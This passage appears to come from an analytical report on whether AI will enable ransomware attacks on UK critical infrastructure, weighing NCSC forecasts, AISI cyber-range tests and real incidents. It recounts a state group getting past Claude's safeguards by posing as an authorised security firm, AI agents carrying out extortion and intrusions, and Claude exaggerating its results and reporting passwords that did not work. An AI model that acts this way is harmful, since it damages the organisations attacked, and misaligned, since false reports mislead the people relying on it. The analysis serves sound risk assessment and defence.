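Two of the people whose replies The IT Nerd published complained that the NCSC was late. John Strand, who owns the security testing firm Black Hills Information Security, wrote that organisations had treated AI-powered attacks as a future problem when, for many of them, it "is here right now". Joshua Marpet of Finite State, which helps manufacturers secure their products, objected to a warning about something that "may" happen. "It's already happening," Marpet wrote.

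Marpet supported this with rough cost estimates. In his example, a criminal could spend $10,000 developing a zero-day, or use a free model to write a manipulative email and some code in 20 minutes. A more ambitious criminal could spend about $120,000 on hardware and run a free Chinese model on it, so that no company could cut off access. Marpet thought one or two successful ransomware attacks would cover the cost. A big gang could plausibly afford this, but a gang that can afford only a few rented tools would find the email more attractive.

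Strand and Marpet are right that criminals already use AI, but the NCSC has said so since January 2024. Marpet's main example is an email, whereas the NCSC was forecasting malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure. An AI-written email that led to an ordinary ransomware attack on a water company would support Marpet's point but would not fulfil the NCSC's forecast. Neither Strand nor Marpet named an attack on UK infrastructure that had fulfilled it.

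A more serious reason to think the warning too mild is that AI may soon need no human direction. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon argued in *Foreign Affairs* that autonomous AI agents could make cyber operations so fast and extensive that they might destabilise global security. The commentary also quotes François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's finance minister, comparing the uncertainty around Anthropic with the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Champagne said of the strait that "we know where it is and we know how large it is", whereas Anthropic presented an "unknown-unknown". He was describing how little officials knew, and that uncertainty could justify less confidence in a forecast as easily as more alarm.

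Autonomy matters so much because each extra hour of work that AI takes over increases the number of possible attacks by more than the hour before. Suppose a ransomware intrusion takes a skilled criminal 50 hours. If AI does 40 of those hours, the criminal has 10 left to do and can carry out five times as many intrusions. If AI does 49, the criminal can carry out 50 times as many. In general, if an intrusion takes *H* hours and AI does *a* of them, the multiplier is *H* / (*H* − *a*), which grows without limit as *a* approaches *H*. When AI does all the work, the cost of computing and the number of vulnerable targets limit the number of attacks, rather than the supply of skilled criminals.

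Automating the last few hours of human work therefore matters more than automating the first forty. The NCSC and people who expect autonomous attacks could agree that AI will do most of the work by 2028 and still expect very different numbers of attacks. Those who expect autonomy also have to show that AI can do the parts criminals now find hardest to hand over, such as recovering when a defender notices them, deciding how much a victim can pay, and getting the money out. These are among the least technical parts of the job, and an agent that is good at finding software flaws may not be good at them.

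A fully autonomous ransomware attack on a UK hospital in 2027 would still fulfil the NCSC's forecast. People who find the warning too mild mostly object that the event it forecast is modest. One company could contain a single attack in a day, whereas hundreds of simultaneous intrusions could overwhelm the few firms that help victims recover.

### The case that AI's part is overstated

Sceptics can cite the NCSC's own figures. If four familiar routes account for 88% of incidents at large organisations, AI is not the main reason attackers get in. An organisation that installed patches promptly, protected its passwords and disconnected what it did not need online would stop many attackers, whether or not they used AI. The sceptics largely agree with the NCSC on the remedy, but they object to putting AI in the headline because a board worried about AI may buy an AI product and leave the 2012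 server in place.

However, the figures show how the attackers got in and not what tools they used, so the 88% figure is as compatible with the NCSC's argument as with the sceptics'. An investigator would record an email as phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. The share of incidents that begin with phishing could therefore stay the same for years while the share of phishing emails written by AI went from none to nearly all.

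Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, made a more specific objection in his reply to the Review. The government had just announced funding for two AI-based schemes, which Krell thought were aimed at finding vulnerabilities. "Discovery was never the hard part," he wrote. Infrastructure operators know about many flaws that they have not fixed, because a patch could disable a controller at a waterworks and cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Engineers who know which pumps can safely stop for five minutes are scarce, and Krell doubted that the public sector could pay enough to attract them.

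Krell accepts that AI is shortening the time between the publication of a flaw and the arrival of a working exploit. But his argument undermines the common inference that industrial equipment will become much easier to attack as AI finds more flaws in it, because attackers may already have more flaws than they need.

Sceptics can also point to the number of incidents. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, according to Constantin, and 337 of them needed its support. It managed 429 incidents in the year to September 2025, according to the government's guide to the Bill. If the two figures count the same thing, the number fell by about a fifth while AI models improved a great deal. The NCSC may have changed its criteria for helping, and a count of incidents is a poor measure of their severity. Horne's warning was also about the months ahead. Still, anyone who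 expects AI to cause an unprecedented rise has to explain why this figure had not begun to show it by August, and Martin reports that experts had not seen a rise in exploitation by November either.

Sceptics also have a good example of exaggeration. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and staff of the company Safe Security, examined more than 2,800 incidents and stated in its subtitle that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". That autumn the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many ransomware gangs, wrote that the paper said almost every major gang used AI, offered no evidence, and was wrong about the gangs he followed. MIT Sloan then took the paper down.

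The paper's figure was for attacks by groups that its writers believed to use AI, whether or not anyone had found AI in the attacks themselves. If a gang carried out 200 attacks in a year and used a chatbot once, to translate a ransom note, a count by gang would include all 200 attacks, while a count by attack would include only one. The share of attacks involving AI could therefore be greatly inflated even if the list of gangs that use AI was correct.

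Nobody has a good figure for the true share of attacks that involve AI, and the withdrawal of a bad estimate does not show that it is low. The episode shows that a figure from a famous university can spread with very little evidence when it suits a company with something to sell. That is a good reason to ask how the researchers behind any later figure decided that an attack involved AI.

A low share would also be compatible with the NCSC's forecast, which requires an expected total of only about two attacks with AI-powered malware by the end of 2028. If a quarter of the hundred or so incidents without a link to a state in that period are ransomware attacks (about 27), then 6–8.5% of them would need to involve AI-powered malware. A sceptic could therefore believe that more than nine in ten ransomware attacks on infrastructure will involve no AI-powered malware, and still agree with the NCSC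 that at least one attack with it is highly likely.

Sceptics often add that agencies and companies profit from alarm. All four people who replied to the Review in The IT Nerd work for security companies, and Safe Security's staff helped write the MIT Sloan paper. The NCSC has an interest too, because public concern about cyber attacks makes it easier to ask ministers for money. But the government announced the £130 million for the two AI schemes about a week before the Review came out, so the warning is very unlikely to have won that money, though it may help protect it. Not all the companies exaggerated, either, since Fredde and Krell argued against some of the more alarming interpretations in their replies.

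A more hostile version of this argument appeared in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* on the day of the speech. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026) quoted Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy, who dismissed the Review's claims about China as grandstanding and said that Western countries were the ones turning advanced AI into a weapon. The article also presented an expert's view that Britain wanted to keep its own ability to attack with AI while preventing other countries from developing a deterrent.

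The NCSC had just named China as the state best placed to use AI against UK infrastructure, so a Chinese company's executive and a Chinese state newspaper had obvious reasons to attack its motives. Xiao's argument also gives little support to the view that AI's role is overstated. Guo and Li back the argument with a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model in offensive operations. If that report is right, a highly skilled intelligence agency thinks AI is worth using in real attacks, which supports the NCSC's belief that AI helps skilled attackers most.

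### Where the views part

None of the people quoted here denies that AI can find software flaws, but they disagree about what it can do in the rest of an intrusion. The NCSC expects people to stay in charge, while those who fear autonomous attacks expect an agent to get from first access to encryption without human help. A good test would put a model, unaided, in a realistic network with defenders trying to remove it. Succeeding on an undefended network is easier, though some infrastructure companies may not be much better defended than that.

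How attackers use AI is a separate question, because criminals adopt a tool only when it is profitable. If stolen passwords and old flaws still bring in enough money, a gang may ignore a new model for years, though the rental market would spread a useful tool quickly. The available evidence both overcounts and undercounts attackers' use of AI. The MIT Sloan paper counted attacks in which nobody had shown that AI played a part, while ordinary incident records miss AI used before the break-in.

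Commentators also disagree about whether infrastructure is a likely victim. Marpet thinks much of it is mainly a target for states, though criminals attack it too. Krell explains that criminals might prefer it because operators put off patching for fear of an outage, and ransomware gangs make their money from the same fear. But an attack on a hospital or a power company attracts far more police attention than one on a furniture shop, and some gangs may avoid infrastructure for that reason. AI could therefore greatly increase ransomware in general while adding few attacks on CNI.

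The NCSC believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage if they invest. Whether they can keep up depends on how quickly they patch. Horne's emphasis on neglected technology suggests that careless organisations have the most to fear from AI, but the proportional increase in exposure may be greatest for fairly careful ones. If attackers now need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into an exploit, and AI cuts this to one day, an office that installs patches after 35 days would be exposed for 34 days instead of five, nearly seven times as long. A waterworks that takes 180 days would be exposed for 179 days instead of 150, an increase of only about a fifth, because it was already exposed for most of the time.

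Writing exploits faster makes even less difference for the water company's 2012 server, which has had no patches since 2023, because attackers have already had years to write exploits for it. AI makes that server more dangerous mainly if it increases the number of people who find it and try to break in. Horne's warning about the scale of exploitation depends on that increase.

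## How well AI finds and exploits software flaws

To attack the water company through its 2012 server, an attacker has to know that the server's login program has a flaw, notice that the company still runs that version, obtain an exploit that works on it, and get from the server to something worth encrypting. AI could help far more with some of these tasks than with others. Horne's claim about scale concerned flaws that organisations have tolerated for years, so evidence that AI can find new flaws supports it only indirectly.

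Finding a new flaw means studying a program for mistakes its makers missed. Recognising a known flaw means checking a live system for an outdated version or a careless setting, and ordinary scanning software has done much of this for decades. Producing a working exploit can be the hard part, because many flaws only crash the program until somebody works out how to use the crash to take control. A whole intrusion combines these skills on one machine after another, and the intruder has to recover when something fails.

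Skill at writing exploits also makes a model more useful for finding flaws. Suppose a model reads 10,000 pieces of code, ten of which contain a serious flaw. It catches eight of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pieces, about 100 false alarms. Only 7% of its reports are correct, and a person has to sort through them all. If the model can also try to exploit each flaw it suspects, a successful exploit proves that the flaw is real, and a person has much less sorting to do.

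### Mythos Preview and the Epoch AI review

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. Only a few major technology companies got access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing by the think tank IAPS. New Zealand's NCSC explained in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that the aim was to prepare the industry before such models spread. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

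Within weeks, some security specialists thought the reaction was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). People with early access also found that the model needed people to run it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested that results might depend less on autonomous hacking than on how well people directed the models and checked their output.

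In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, considering both Anthropic's description of a leap and the sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, Epoch concluded that the jump in ability to write exploits was real and large, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch could not tell whether the model had made finding flaws much easier in practice, because companies in Project Glasswing had also started spending far more on looking for them.

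The number of flaws found can rise because companies spend more on looking or because they find more per dollar. If they spend ten times as much and find six times as many flaws, they will announce a record even though they found 40% fewer per dollar. Anthropic's initiative was worth more than $100 million. A ransomware gang can rent a better model but can't match that budget, so a rise that came mainly from spending would be weak evidence of what criminals could find.

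Test results from later models support the jump in exploits more than they settle the question about finding flaws. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months and 42.4% on a harder test, ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. The score may have been lower on recent flaws because models had learned from published accounts of the older ones, or because the recent flaws are harder.

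The perfect score on older flaws may matter more to Horne's argument than the 39%, because neglected servers are full of them. But criminals can often download ready-made exploits for these flaws, so AI helps least with them. It would help more with old flaws that nobody has written an exploit for, perhaps because few organisations use the software.

There is also some direct evidence that a model can find flaws without a person directing each step. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browser and operating system targets by itself. This doesn't show how much it costs to find each flaw, which was also Epoch's difficulty with Mythos Preview.

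### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best-known flaws that researchers have found with AI are two in the programming language PHP, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, and governments and companies rushed to fix the flaws before Horne's speech. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called the discovery one of AI's most consequential in security so far. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

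The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, gave a more complicated account, which Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The history of one flaw went back to an outside security audit in 2024. Engineers could not agree on a fix because the options risked breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash a server, or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code remotely, so it did not seem urgent, and work stalled and restarted for months. The two flaws drew serious attention only in August 2026, after AI companies reviewed the code.

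AP and Constantin's headline credited AI with finding both flaws. OpenAI claimed only that the security firm Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to identify one of them, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). PHP's developers already knew about the flaw from the 2024 audit, whoever raised it again in 2026, but they changed their view of how dangerous it was. AI therefore probably contributed mainly by showing what an attacker could do with that flaw, which fits Epoch's finding that models had improved more clearly at exploitation than at discovery.

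The PHP flaw is a better example of Horne's argument than the headlines suggest. Skilled people had tolerated it for two years because it looked too difficult to exploit, and that judgement became unsafe once an AI-assisted review drew attention to the flaw. Many organisations have made similar judgements about their old systems, and few will get a warning from a well-meaning reviewer before attackers find the flaws.

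It is uncertain whether AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reported that Amazon recorded an attempted exploit on 17 October, four days before the fixes, but could not determine whether it would have worked on a real system. Even if nobody broke in, the flaws caused serious disruption because, according to Greig, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day the fixes came out.

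### How much of the rise in patches is due to AI

As evidence of the new scale, Horne cited the number of repairs, including more than a thousand to the Linux kernel in a month. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the Five Eyes statement in June. AI is the most plausible cause of much of this increase. The companies that make widely used software had begun searching it for flaws with new models only a few months earlier, and nobody has suggested another change of similar size.

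Putting a percentage on AI's share is much harder. Someone would have to record how each flaw was found, then estimate how many of them people would have found without AI. For example, if researchers used AI to find 600 of the thousand kernel flaws but would have found 200 of those without it, AI added 400. The extra spending complicates the estimate, because a company that hires 50 people to search with AI would have found more flaws even if it had given them older tools.

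The counts also depend on what developers classify as a vulnerability. The kernel's developers include almost any bug that might affect security, because so much other software relies on the kernel, and many of these bugs would be useless to a ransomware gang. Fixes also usually arrive together in an update, so administrators don't have to install each one separately.

A high monthly count may not last, because AI models are searching decades of code and the first thorough search should find more flaws than the second. If developers introduce new flaws more slowly than AI finds the old ones, the count will eventually fall and the software will be safer than before. The owner of the 2012 server won't benefit, because its maker no longer issues patches. Fixes to newer versions may even help attackers find flaws that the old version shares.

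### Recognising known flaws in live systems

Horne's claim rests mainly on AI's ability to recognise known weaknesses in real networks, the skill that headline benchmarks measure least. In one trial, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models before and after release, spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their own research platform. AISI reported that they found and fixed several real problems. The government has since had similar results from scanning its own networks.

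RUSI's guest commentary cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of security testing on live company networks. Martin's September article reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security evaluations. They exploited weaknesses that nobody had planted for them, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

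A competent person could have found most of these weaknesses, so AI's advantage here is mainly the number of places it can look. If examining one organisation takes an hour, a criminal working 40 hours a week can examine about 2,000 a year. A hundred copies of a model working at the same speed, but around the clock, can examine 2,400 a day. This is the clearest way AI could allow exploitation on a new scale, even if the models are not exceptionally skilled.

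More searching for flaws should eventually lead to more break-ins, but no matching rise had appeared by the time Horne spoke. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks but said attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

### Tests of whole intrusions

AISI has tested AI models' hacking skill since 2023. It first questioned models in chat, then gave them short, separate challenges in which a model breaks into a target and retrieves a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

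To compare models with people, AISI timed human experts on over a third of its challenges and used expert estimates for the rest. It then worked out the length of challenge, in human time, that each model could complete 80% of the time on a fixed budget. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. They solved nearly all of the six longest challenges, so AISI could no longer measure how much they had improved.

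Real intrusions require many such steps in a row, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to work through by itself.

| Range | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended office network | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, a newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weakly defended network with operational technology | Newer version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
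| Zero Energy | Hardened office network | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The attack in The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model has to steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software to steal data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, though it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6.

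Progress on these ranges can look sudden partly because the attacks have so many steps. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *q*, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes all 32 steps with probability *q*³². Raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% therefore doubles the chance of completing the attack, from 30% to 60%. Real models can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, but small gains per step still compound over a long attack.

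Small differences between models mean little when each had only ten runs. Less than a month after Anthropic's announcement, GPT-5.5 was almost level with Mythos Preview, completing two runs to its three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Even the newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed six, could have done better by luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of completing each run, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had completed that range before.

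Cooling Tower is the public AISI test closest to Horne's worry about sluice gates and electricity switching. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the whole range in three of ten attempts. This shows that operational technology is not a barrier in itself, though Cooling Tower is a small simulation and its designers built in a way through.

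Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. They have no defenders, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. A long attack also gives defenders more chances to notice it. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing each of 32 steps, it would catch 81% of intrusions by the end.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full run at one of these ranges at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately, but neither of them got close to finishing The Last Ones. At $1.19 a run, a criminal could afford many failed attempts, though repeating them would help only if the model didn't fail at the same step each time.

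### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved a much harder range, Zero Energy. Despite its name, the range simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power station. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range, unlike The Last Ones, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," in a post that Constantin (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

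The models started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the company's research division, which would give them control of its Windows machines. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI gave the models this goal and no other guidance. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments they designed, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

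GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, the one featured in headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost of $168, the $10,000 that Marpet thought a criminal might spend developing one zero-day would pay for about 60 attempts. Twelve successes in a row is impressive even for so few runs, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would do that about one time in twenty.

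Some newspapers compared the five hours it took to pass the test with the five months it took to build it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that these are different tasks. A fair comparison would need a team of human attackers working on the same network.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the training and filters that make the public versions refuse or limit such work. It had also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This mistake matters for judging whether AI can break in from outside, but less for judging the ransomware threat, because gangs can buy a foothold inside a network.

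Other conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work properly in the simulation. The systems also had no patches from September 2026 or later, although many real organisations are at least that far behind. But the network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old systems, which can give an attacker extra ways in. An infrastructure company with a poorly maintained network might therefore be an easier target than Zero Energy, if the model could navigate it.

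Zero Energy's biggest omission was a security team to watch for attacks and respond to them. It had only automated software on each machine that tried to block them. In the median run, a security team would have had 15 hours to notice the attack. However, those hours could fall outside normal office hours, since a criminal could start the model at 6pm on a Friday and have the administrator's password by 9:30am on Saturday.

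Some evidence suggests that AI is still weak at avoiding detection. The testing company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, succeeding 100% of the time against 85%, but no better at avoiding detection, at 52% against 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result for the same model, but both findings could well be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had a misconfigured router and a missing protection.

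AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. It also thinks they support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", OpenAI's highest risk category for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability but does not test the first, because the network was simulated.

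### The NCSC's December post

The NCSC, which had helped AISI design the range, responded to AISI's results the same day with a post by Peter Haigh about a "major step change". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, which quotes the post at length, the NCSC cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, and that such attacks would probably be detectable.

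This judgement concerns the models' capabilities, while the November forecast was about how attackers will use them. The NCSC did not give a new probability for a ransomware attack on infrastructure or change the 2028 date. "Possible – perhaps likely" is vaguer than "highly likely", and "possible" does not appear on the intelligence yardstick.

The post undermines some of the reasoning behind the November forecast. In the Review, the NCSC expected AI mainly to extend familiar techniques, with people directing most attacks. In May 2025 it had thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. But when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, the model carried out most of such an attack in a simulation, without human help and partly through what AISI called "original and experimental security research". The NCSC could not have used that result, because the Review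 had come out a week earlier. The simulation is still a long way from a real attack on a defended company, but the NCSC's assumptions about autonomy now look too cautious.

Good evidence can barely move a forecast that is already close to 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that the Zero Energy result is twice as likely if the forecast is going to come true than if it is not. A probability of 85% then rises to 92%. Someone who had given a 30% chance to a bolder forecast, in which an AI agent carries out most of the intrusion, should move to 46%. The December evidence therefore matters most to people who doubted that criminals would use autonomous agents by 2028.

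The NCSC expects open-weight models, which criminals can run without safeguards, to reach comparable ability during 2027. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, they would catch up with November 2026's leading models between March and June 2027. The gap could be longer this time, because AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would match the sudden jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Even if they took a full year, criminals would have such a model for more than twelve months before the end of 2028, and no company could cut them off by closing their accounts.

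## Whether criminals and states already use AI in attacks

Criminals and states have used AI in real attacks since at least 2025, and by autumn 2026 some were using AI agents to carry out most of an intrusion. The known cases are less impressive than the results on AISI's simulated networks, because the attackers mostly exploited old flaws, and people still chose the victims and set up the equipment. None of the best-documented cases matches the NCSC's forecast of a ransomware attack on UK infrastructure, though one or two come close.

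### Cases from 2025

Anthropic published some of the most detailed accounts, all of which describe people misusing its own model, Claude. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had extorted money from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude Code, a version of the model that can run commands on a computer. Claude looked for ways into the networks, collected passwords and helped copy data out. It also analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal directed the work and sometimes demanded more than $500,000, threatening to publish the data rather than encrypting anything.

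In this case, an AI agent carried out the intrusion under a person's supervision, which fits only the loosest use of "AI-powered malware". If one of the 17 victims had been a British hospital and the attack had come after November 2026, it would probably have fulfilled the forecast. The case also weakens one reason for doubting that AI can take over a whole ransomware attack, because Claude was already helping to set the ransom, which had looked like a job criminals would have to do themselves.

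The same Anthropic report describes a UK-based criminal who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not write the difficult parts alone. The finished programs contained no AI, so this case fits only the modest meaning of "AI-enabled". Anthropic could tell what Claude had contributed because it had the seller's conversations with the model.

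In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Its operators used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and got past the safeguards by pretending to be a security company doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. If those percentages are a fair guide to hours of labour, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. But Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released no technical evidence that other companies could use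 to verify its account.

The evidence from 2025 is weaker for attacks using malware that calls on a model as it runs. In August 2025 the security company ESET said it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program sent written instructions to an open-weight model, then ran the scripts the model returned to search for files, copy them and encrypt them. Researchers at New York University soon recognised it as their own prototype, which they had uploaded to a public malware-scanning site during testing. PromptLock had no victims, but it showed that the design could work.

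Google reported in November 2025 that APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, had used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program used an AI model hosted online to generate commands for gathering documents and details of the computer, then ran them. It is unclear what APT28 gained from this, because a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. A second program, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code so that security software would not recognise it, but it was still experimental and could not break into anything.

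### The JadePuffer ransomware attack

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion operation it named JadePuffer. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reported it as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had planned and carried out from start to finish without human direction.

The agent broke into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. It searched the server for anything valuable, including cloud passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services. It then moved to the victim's working database and used another known flaw to become an administrator. It encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and left a ransom note that it had written itself, with a Bitcoin address. When one login failed, the agent corrected the problem in 31 seconds.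 It explained its reasoning throughout in code comments.

Sysdig's Michael Clark soon qualified the claim that no human was involved. He told CyberScoop that a person had set up and steered the operation, supplied its servers and picked the victim, in an interview that Сизов (2026) summarised in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*. Somebody had also stolen the database password in an earlier break-in and supplied it to the operation. Clark's account is compatible with Sysdig's claim about the technical work, but it suggests that JadePuffer worked very fast under human direction rather than independently.

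Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'*, reports that the attack lost the data it encrypted, so paying the ransom would have been unlikely to get the records back. If this became widely known, it would also hurt the attackers, because people pay ransoms in the hope of recovering their files.

JadePuffer meets two of the criteria an outsider could use to check the NCSC's forecast, because it involved encryption with a ransom demand and an AI agent carried out most of the intrusion. It does not meet the date criterion, and Sysdig did not disclose the victim, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attack hit critical infrastructure in any country.

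### Attack frameworks in autumn 2026

AI-assisted attacks became much more common once attackers could download an "agentic offensive framework" instead of building their own agents. These frameworks connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools and let it run them in a loop. Security companies built many of them for red teaming, in which an organisation pays people to attack its own network and report the weaknesses. The best known is ARTEX.

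The NCSC announced on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen a marked rise in attacks of this sort since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The frameworks searched the victims' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tried to exploit them in quick succession. Some services went down. In other cases the attackers gained a foothold that agents or people then used for further work, according to passages that the NCSC's chief technology officer quotes in Whitehouse (2026), *CTO at NCSC Summary*.

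Martin reported that the NCSC described the frameworks as fast, thorough, quick to learn from failed attempts and inexpensive to run. Attackers ran them on cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. AI companies rely on closing criminals' accounts as a safeguard, and the resellers weaken it. A criminal who rents access through a reseller can move to another account the same day.

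The attackers' AI agents had common tools that a typical attacker could already get, and the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later frameworks might do more to avoid detection. In mid-November, Whitehouse had described the flaws as "low sophistication and well understood" and the activity as the new normal for the internet. For Whitehouse, the risk was that the volume of activity might overwhelm the people who have to respond.

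Google made a stronger claim about autonomy than the NCSC. In November its threat intelligence group reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent to run what was described as the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system wrote and launched exploits without human involvement, though the flaws it targeted already had patches (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Like the NCSC, Google found that such tools were faster but less stealthy. It also found both state-linked groups and criminals adopting frameworks in which several agents divide up the work (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

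Sysdig's July case and Google's November case can't both be the first fully automated attack unless "fully" means different things. In JadePuffer a person provided a stolen password, whereas exploit_agent gained access on its own, though somebody still decided to build and use it. Google's evidence shows that people have left the exploitation stage to AI, which is a narrower but better-supported claim than Otto's headline.

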